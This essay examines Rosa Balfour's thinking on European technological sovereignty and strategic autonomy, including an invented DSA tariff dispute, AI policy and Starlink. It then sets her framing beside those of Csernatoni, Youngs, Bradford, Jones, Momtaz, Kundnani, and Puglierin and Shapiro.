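Talk of technological sovereignty can also strain the partnerships Balfour wants. She and Ülgen write that when EU policymakers use the term, developing countries hear "digital divide", the gap between societies that have digital technology and those that lack it. They may suspect that Europe is building an industry for itself and leaving them as customers. This is in tension with her later claim that Europe's technology rules are attractive abroad, but both could be true. People in Kenya or Indonesia might welcome stronger privacy protections and still resent policies that keep computing capacity in rich countries. She and Ülgen ask the EU to acknowledge how its policies affect others but do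 not say what it should offer them in technology.

Balfour and Ülgen also expect governments to face hard choices at home about which industries and companies to favour. They write that industrial transitions always have losers, and that a decade of austerity has weakened the welfare systems that would have to help them.

### An illustration: tariffs over digital rules

In an invented example, the Commission fines an American social media company under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how online platforms deal with illegal content and other risks. The US government then threatens to impose a 25 percent tariff on European cars in one month unless the Commission withdraws the fine.

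Something close to this happened in August 2025. The EU and the United States concluded a trade framework that left out the EU's digital laws. Four days later, Trump threatened tariffs and export controls against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory, according to the Delors Centre's *Why the DSA is not up for negotiation*. The EU pushed back that week, Semafor reported in *EU hits back at Trump tariff threat* (2025). In *Digital sovereignty*, Burwell and Propp (2026) warn that further conflict over technology regulation could endanger a trading relationship worth $1.5 trillion.

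Applied to the invented case, Balfour's reasoning begins with Europe's dependence on the United States. Carmakers depend on American buyers, but Washington could also restrict AI models or cut military help for Ukraine. Trade officials working alone would probably recommend giving way, because one fine is small compared with Europe's car exports. Officials who enforce the DSA would object that every other platform would then ask its own government for the same favour. Ifri (2026), a French think tank, likewise argues that any concession would undermine the EU's credibility. Someone has to weigh all of this together, which is why Balfour asked on the podcast how the EU could make "linkages across policy dossiers".

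The EU also has leverage because the social media company wants European users and advertisers. It could threaten to restrict the company's business, perhaps through the anti-coercion instrument, the EU's law against economic pressure. Its position would be stronger than in a dispute with a cloud provider, because Europeans could manage without one social network more easily than hospitals could manage without their records. Investment in alternatives therefore also makes Europe's threats more believable, but it has to come years before the dispute. It would matter even more if Washington replaced the tariff with an export control, which can cut off users immediately rather than acting through prices.

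EU governments might be unwilling to use their leverage, for different reasons. Countries that make cars would want a quick settlement. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, would worry about investment, and countries near Russia would worry about losing American protection. Similar differences left the EU's counter-tariffs unused in 2025.

When the 2024 podcast's host asked Balfour for advice to the Commission's president, she endorsed a proposal by António Costa, president of the European Council, for retreats where leaders could agree on a shared strategy for officials to carry out. In this case, leaders might agree to compensate regions that lost car exports, so that the countries most exposed to retaliation had less reason to block a response. They would probably need to agree on this before the tariff threat. Balfour does not propose this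 particular bargain, but her argument requires this kind of agreement.

### How much does she say about AI?

Balfour says very little about AI. On the 2024 podcast, Momtaz listed competition with large American technology companies, including in AI, first among four challenges facing Europe. Balfour replied with her own list of Ukraine, trade and China. In April 2025 she spoke on a panel about tariffs at the Global Technology Summit in New Delhi, and her reported remarks there concern trade. Asianet Newsable's *Europe Has 'Toolbox' to Activate Against US Coercion*, an interview from the same summit, is about European security and reliance on the United States.

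By 2026, Balfour had included AI in her account of European dependence and was asking about its regulation. The two podcasts, her 2024 chapter and her 2025 articles on a stronger Europe do not set out a detailed policy on AI models, chips, computing power or AI safety. Her Carnegie colleague Raluca Csernatoni wrote the 2024 report's chapter on technology, so that chapter's recommendations, such as creating European "tech champions", are Csernatoni's.

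EU policy has meanwhile become more specific. On 3 June 2026 the Commission presented a European Technological Sovereignty Package to reduce reliance on foreign technology, which RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* describes as a response to the Draghi report. Europe still lags far behind the United States and China. Schaefer (2026), in *How the EU became a digital colony*, calls Europe's share of AI computing power and models "marginal", and Blockmans (2026), in *Tech tightrope. Elements for a positive transatlantic agenda*, finds that the two countries dominate key areas of advanced AI, cloud computing and chips. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, was still in place when Balfour asked Bradford about a pause. Brussels has also moved to loosen its digital rules through a "digital omnibus", which ECFR's *Thrown under the omnibus* criticises for encouraging American coercion.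 In November, The Irish Times' *Is the European Union getting real about ending tech dependence?* (2026) judged that Brussels was moving in the right direction but could push national governments further.

Balfour's work offers little guidance on whether Europe should build its own advanced AI models or make better use of those developed elsewhere, a choice that underlies these measures. The EU's main aim is to help European companies develop such models, but Bruegel's *Europe’s artificial intelligence strategy should be built on European strengths* (2026) argues that Europe has more to gain from sound regulation and from adopting the best models available anywhere. Adoption would be cheaper and leave money for the defence and green investment Balfour wants. But it would also deepen the reliance on American AI that she describes, unless European companies could switch suppliers quickly if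 a government cut one off.

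## How does her framing compare with that of other analysts?

Balfour has not said whether Europe should build its own advanced AI or buy it from others. Several of her Carnegie Europe colleagues have written about technology in much more detail. Most share her view that Europe depends too heavily on the United States and China, but they differ on whether sovereignty is a useful goal, what Europe should build or control, how far it can stay open, and how to deal with the two powers.

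### Is technological sovereignty a useful goal?

Balfour calls technological sovereignty a contradiction in terms. Raluca Csernatoni, who studies defence and emerging technologies at Carnegie Europe, treats it as a practical programme and a central part of autonomy. *The EU’s Rise as a Defense Technological Power* (Csernatoni, 2021) divides technological sovereignty into defence research, investment in civilian research and digitalisation, the protection of infrastructure and supplies, and regulation.

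On this view, sovereignty is a matter of degree, and budgets are a rough measure of it. The Commission first proposed €13 billion for the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, but governments cut that to about €8 billion. The fund sets aside up to 8 percent for disruptive technologies, or at most about €640 million over seven years. Balfour's point that technology crosses borders is a weak objection to a programme of this kind, but Csernatoni's own figures support Balfour's doubt about Europe's capacity.

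Trump's re-election made Csernatoni's language more urgent. In *Europe’s Wake-Up Call for Tech Leadership*, Csernatoni (2024) wrote that Brussels must secure technological sovereignty or remain dependent on foreign-controlled technology. Six months later, Ülgen interviewed her about the obstacles in *Can the EU Achieve Its Tech Ambitions?* (Csernatoni and Ülgen, 2025). The Commission writes the rules of the single market, she said, but most public money for innovation comes from national budgets. France and Germany support joint projects in principle but protect their own companies in practice. Smaller countries fear that a common plan would favour the large ones, and some eastern and Baltic members prefer American standards because they still see Washington as a vital security partner. Balfour finds a split between EU and national powers where trade meets defence, and Csernatoni finds one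 within technology policy.

Richard Youngs, who works on democracy at Carnegie Europe, is more concerned with who would exercise sovereignty. In *Rethinking EU Digital Policies* (2025), he accepts that the EU needs tougher rules for large companies and more technology of its own. But he objects that these measures strengthen states and European companies without giving citizens much say over either. A European technology giant might be no more democratic than an American one, and EU governments with low democratic standards tend to use AI to strengthen executive control.

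Youngs wants the EU to add "tech citizenship", which would give citizens influence over how technology develops and how governments use it. Part of the plan extends existing experiments. Citizens' assemblies could use AI to sort arguments and find points of agreement, voters could use it to check politicians' records, and referendums could cover the role of technology companies. But he thinks such tools have had modest effects so far, and he worries that software built to find consensus will narrow the debate, so he also wants the EU to support protest movements and local activists who build their own digital tools. He contrasts Europe with Taiwan, where the Sunflower Movement led to vTaiwan, a platform for public deliberation.

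Youngs's idea of tech citizenship is close to Balfour's call for a democratic reboot, but more specific. One difficulty is that the EU would be helping movements that may campaign against it. Youngs also gives no budget. Tech citizenship would not help a hospital that lost its American cloud service next week, though Youngs offers it as a supplement to sovereignty, not a replacement. His diagnosis has held up well. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, found that most proposals in the Commission's 2026 technology package aim at autonomy, control and industrial capacity, and that the vision of how to govern critical digital systems is less developed.

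### What should Europe build or control?

Csernatoni's 2024 list includes data centres, industrial platforms, AI, quantum computing, semiconductors, and energy and space technology. She does not want Europe to copy the lightly regulated American model. She expects high standards to attract companies that value compliance, but gives no example of one that has moved to Europe for this reason.

Anu Bradford would be more selective about which dependencies Europe tries to reduce. She and Noah Barkin, Balfour's guests on Carnegie Europe's 2026 podcast, both work outside Brussels, she in New York and he in Berlin. Bradford considers complete technological sovereignty an illusion, because no country can bring the whole AI supply chain home. She therefore argues that Europe should work out which dependencies would hurt most. It could live without X, Elon Musk's social network, but it cannot defend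 itself without defence technology. She thinks Europeans have concentrated too much on AI models, which need enormous amounts of energy and capital, and should compete in applying AI, especially in their strong industrial sectors.

Jones had reached a similar position in 2024. He said that the more important "tech challenge" concerned technology in the economist's sense of getting more output from the same labour and capital. A toolmaker that uses a model to halve its design time becomes more productive, even if the model is American. Bruegel, the Brussels economics think tank, also puts adoption ahead of a race to build models.

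The risk is that someone withdraws the model. In June 2026 a group of AI researchers published *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario meant to show that Europe will become irrelevant if it fails to compete at the frontier of AI. According to Hendrix (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Problem, from Brussels to Bengaluru*, the American restrictions on Anthropic followed within days, although the scenario had placed such an event in 2029. Given this risk, Bradford's advice can work only if European companies keep a fallback, perhaps a weaker model that they run on their own computers.

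She attributes Europe's lag in technology less to regulation than to a digital market still divided by national rules, a shortage of capital for growing companies, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and America's greater success in attracting talent. She thinks US immigration policy now gives Europe a chance to attract more of that talent. She predicts that even if the EU abolished the AI Act today, large numbers of AI companies would not emerge in Europe within five years. Csernatoni also considers the AI Act milder than its critics say, but in 2024 she listed regulatory burdens among the reasons Europe trails in AI. Both are more definite than Balfour, who asked whether to pause regulation but did not give her own answer.

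Bradford puts competitiveness at the centre of her programme. Marietje Schaake, of the Brussels think tank International Center for Future Generations, and von Thun argue in *Europe Is Fighting the Wrong Tech Battle* that Europe's "flawed competitiveness obsession" endangers its technological future, as do Trump and the big technology companies.

Satellites are a difficult case for all these positions. In October 2026 Ukrainian forces suddenly lost part of their access to Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX. Von Thun (2026) writes in *Musk's Starlink Sabotage Exposes Europe's Kill Switch Vulnerabilities* that the restrictions affected terminals moving faster than 160 kilometres an hour, such as those on drones and helicopters. The US government had not formally ordered the restrictions, so both it and Musk could deny responsibility. The anti-coercion instrument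 would be hard to use against this kind of pressure, because EU governments would first have to agree that another government was behind it.

Judy Dempsey (2026), who writes for Carnegie Europe's blog, counts two such restrictions in six weeks in *Starlink Should Make Europe Act Strategically*. Ukrainian officials took them as pressure on Zelensky to make concessions in peace talks. Dempsey wants Europe to have its own system, but says the companies trying to build one lack money, scale, know-how and political backing. The precedents are discouraging, since governments held up Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, to protect their national industries, and France and Germany abandoned a €100 billion fighter jet after Dassault and Airbus fell out over leadership, costs and the division of work.

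Galileo eventually entered service, so these quarrels may delay a project without stopping it. The EU has also begun to respond to Starlink by backing competitors and drafting new rules, according to a Politico report cited in NV's *EU moves to curb Elon Musk’s Starlink dominance with five-pronged strategy* (2026). Dempsey notes that the American ambassador has threatened "devastating" retaliation if Europe favours its own companies when satellite spectrum arrangements come up for renewal.

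Dempsey's account supports Balfour's view that member states are Europe's main obstacle. It is harder to reconcile with Balfour's remark that technology has no borders. Starlink's signal crosses borders easily, but very few people, all in the United States, can decide who receives it.

### How far can Europe stay open?

Balfour wants to keep Europe open partly because its economy relies heavily on trade. Bradford adds a technological reason. Every country needs components it cannot make, so Europe can use what others need, such as ASML's chipmaking machines, as leverage and work with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand on the rest. She points out that the United States accounts for only 13 percent of EU trade. In cloud computing, however, none of these partners could quickly replace the American companies.

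Csernatoni's discussion of quantum computing shows what Europe might lose by closing itself off. European quantum projects often depend on American hardware and expertise. She warns that a dispute over AI rules could deter American investors and slow joint research. She recommends that Europe spend more at home and protect research ties through bilateral agreements. In practice, this is close to Balfour's position, even if the two view the word "sovereignty" differently.

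Barkin accepts more protection. Twenty years ago China made European companies share technology and form joint ventures in return for access to its market, and some Europeans would now like to do the same to Chinese makers of batteries and electric cars. Barkin doubts that these companies will agree while they can export to Europe at a profit, so he thinks the EU would need trade barriers first. Balfour and Ülgen worry that other countries will copy such barriers. Barkin argues that tariffs give European industry time, which it must use to innovate.

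Ülgen's 2026 article on supply chains suggests a way to limit protection, because it singles out imports whose suppliers are few and hard to replace. This criterion would include rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, but exclude many consumer goods.

Poorer countries may resent Europe's pursuit of technological sovereignty, and Balfour and Ülgen do not say what Europe should offer them. Innovation economist Francesca Bria (2026) proposes an offer in *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era*, a brief for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, the Brussels think tank whose magazine carried Balfour's 2019 definition of strategic autonomy. Bria supports the EuroStack, a proposed system of connected technologies developed in Europe, and wants to combine it with close cooperation with the Global South. The partners would treat AI, data and computing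 power as global public goods.

Bria's plan fits Balfour's multilateralism better than most plans for sovereignty do. Europe could share software with Kenya at little cost, but computing power is harder to share, because European laboratories would lose any supercomputer time given to Kenyan ones.

### Must Europe choose between Washington and Beijing?

Erik Jones told Balfour on Carnegie Europe's podcast in late 2024 that Europe would ultimately have to choose between the United States and China, an answer he warned she would not like. He argued that Washington no longer wanted the old rules-based system and that Beijing wanted it only as a weapon against Washington. Countries such as India and Indonesia would each try to play a middle role in their own way, which he thought would make interdependence impossible to manage. He said picking a side would cost many European companies a lot of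 money, but he saw no alternative.

Balfour had said a few minutes earlier that the EU did not want to choose, though others might force it to. She feared the EU would put European interests ahead of everyone else's and abandon its traditional support for multilateralism. To some extent Jones was making a forecast and Balfour was stating a preference, so both could be right. Jones did not say which side Europe should take.

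Since then, neither power has made itself an attractive choice. Washington threatened European countries with tariffs over Greenland. Barkin said in 2026 that Chinese officials were telling Europeans "your best friend is gone" and expecting concessions. China also issued new decrees threatening retaliation if Europe reduced its reliance on Chinese suppliers. Jones's other claim, that the old system is not coming back, has held up better. Balfour spoke in 2026 of a "zero-sum world", but she wanted Europe to keep investing in its reputation as a cooperative power.

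Barkin believes Europe underestimates its leverage over China. By his figures, China makes about a third of the world's manufactured goods, a share that could approach half by 2030, but accounts for only about 13 percent of global demand. With the American market closing, China needs European buyers. However, it can retaliate by withholding materials that European factories cannot do without, and Beijing can make that decision far more quickly than twenty-seven governments can agree to restrict access to their market.

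Bradford wants Europe to stop giving in to Washington, since each concession encourages another demand. She mentions that the anti-coercion instrument would let the EU refuse to respect some American companies' intellectual property rights. When Balfour asked how the EU could connect trade, technology and defence, Bradford took up the Dutch historian Luuk van Middelaar's idea of an economic security council, where the officials in charge of each would meet. Balfour has described the problem well but has not proposed an institution to deal with it.

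Rym Momtaz, who edits Carnegie Europe's blog, is harsher than Balfour about European leaders. In *Europe’s Claim to Geopolitical Power Isn’t Passing the Trump Test*, Momtaz (2025) accused them of proclaiming independence while promising to buy more American weapons and gas with money that could have built up European industry. Later that month, the EU accepted Trump's unfavourable trade deal. Balfour now also opposes placating Trump.

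A year later Momtaz found much the same gap between claims and conduct. In Carnegie Europe's *Europe’s Self-Confidence Problem* (2026), she wrote that European leaders see the EU as a superpower but cannot get a seat in negotiations on their own continent's security. After an attempted drone attack on a Romanian gas project that August, von der Leyen spoke of "hybrid warfare", which Momtaz considered a euphemism. Balfour attributes European hesitation largely to habits formed inside the alliance, whereas Momtaz blames fear of far-right voters and of confronting a major power. That fear may persist after the officials who grew up with the alliance have left office.

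Of these analysts, four have views that can be set beside Balfour's on every point:

| | Is sovereignty a useful goal? | What to build or control | How open? | Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balfour | No, the EU lacks it and technology has no borders | Defence, digital and green investment together | Open trade and shared rules | Avoid choosing; stop placating Trump |
| Csernatoni | Yes, as a matter of degree | Cloud, chips, AI and quantum | Open to trusted partners | Rely less on both; keep research ties with the US |
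| Youngs | Yes, if citizens share in it | Public digital infrastructure under democratic control | Wary of zero-sum rivalry | Resist both countries' technology dominance |
| Bradford | Only in part; full sovereignty is an illusion | Essential technologies and industrial uses of AI | Work with other democracies | Use Europe's market as leverage |
| Jones | Yes, where only EU decisions work | Innovation that raises productivity | The old trading system will not return | Choose one |

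### Is strategic autonomy wishful thinking?

Momtaz thinks European leaders are failing to act on a sound idea, whereas Hans Kundnani, a British writer on European politics, thinks the idea itself is confused. In an essay for the American magazine Dissent, Kundnani described the consensus that Europe must unite and "Trump-proof" itself as an "extraordinary collective failure" by foreign policy experts. He wrote that they were repeating the arguments of 2016 without considering how Europe had changed.

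Kundnani (2025), in *The magical thinking behind European unity*, points out that Britain, which matters greatly to European security, has left the EU, and that hard-right parties hold power in several member states and feel closer to Trump than to Macron. Rifts with Washington also tend to divide Europeans, as the Iraq war did in 2003. His most original argument is that strategic autonomy would not make EU countries independent, because they would rely on one another instead of Washington. They would rely most on France, which is the only EU country with nuclear weapons and might elect a far-right president in 2027. He calls the belief that Europe only needs enough will "European security voluntarism".

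Kundnani does not name Balfour, but three weeks after his article appeared, she published one with "Trump-Proof" in the headline. She does address the far right, which she treats as one of the main obstacles to a stronger Europe and studied at length that September. She also has an answer on Britain, which the coalition of the willing brings back into European security without EU membership. *How Europeans can go beyond “limiting unpredictability”*, a more recent paper from Kundnani's former employer, ECFR, similarly advises Europeans to give up "the illusion of uniform progress".

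Balfour does not answer Kundnani's argument about France. A coalition of the willing can bypass Hungary, but it cannot easily bypass a country that helped organise it and has the EU's only nuclear weapons. Momtaz's blog recently reported the French far right at 35 percent in the polls. Balfour does not explain why Poland should trust a French guarantee that a President Le Pen or Bardella might inherit. Kundnani himself suggests a possible reply, which is that either might be more predictable than Trump, and that France's interests are arguably closer to its neighbours' than America's are.

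His objection is weaker for technology. A German ministry that moved its records from an American cloud to a French one would depend on France, but a French government that cut off the service would have to answer to EU courts, whereas no such court could enforce a promise to use nuclear weapons.

A second criticism concerns the gap between Europe's ambition and its power. In *The art of vassalisation*, Jana Puglierin and Jeremy Shapiro (2023) of the European Council on Foreign Relations argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had left Europeans more dependent on America, after years of talk about autonomy. They begin with Chancellor Scholz's refusal to send German Leopard tanks to Ukraine until Washington agreed to send tanks of its own, although Britain had already promised some.

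They trace this dependence to a growing imbalance. In 2008 the EU's economy was somewhat larger than America's; by 2022 the American economy had reached $25 trillion, against $19.8 trillion for the EU and Britain together. Part of that gap reflects the euro's fall against the dollar. American military spending also rose by $145 billion between 2008 and 2021, compared with only $22 billion for Europe.

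Balfour partly answers the military argument by pointing to the growth of European defence budgets and aid to Ukraine. The argument about technology is harder to answer. Puglierin and Shapiro expected European fines on American technology companies to fail without local alternatives, AI to deepen American dominance, and the Brussels effect to weaken as Europe fell behind. Balfour replies, in effect, that people outside Europe want human-centred rules. Even if they do, a company with no European rival can still delay its products or ask the White House for help. Bradford herself admits she did not foresee how far American pressure might erode the EU's freedom to regulate.

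Puglierin and Shapiro also argue that Europeans cannot know what they would do with more autonomy because they have not agreed who would decide in a crisis. Balfour has long made a similar complaint. The leaders' retreats she favours might help governments agree, but they would not settle who decides when governments cannot agree.
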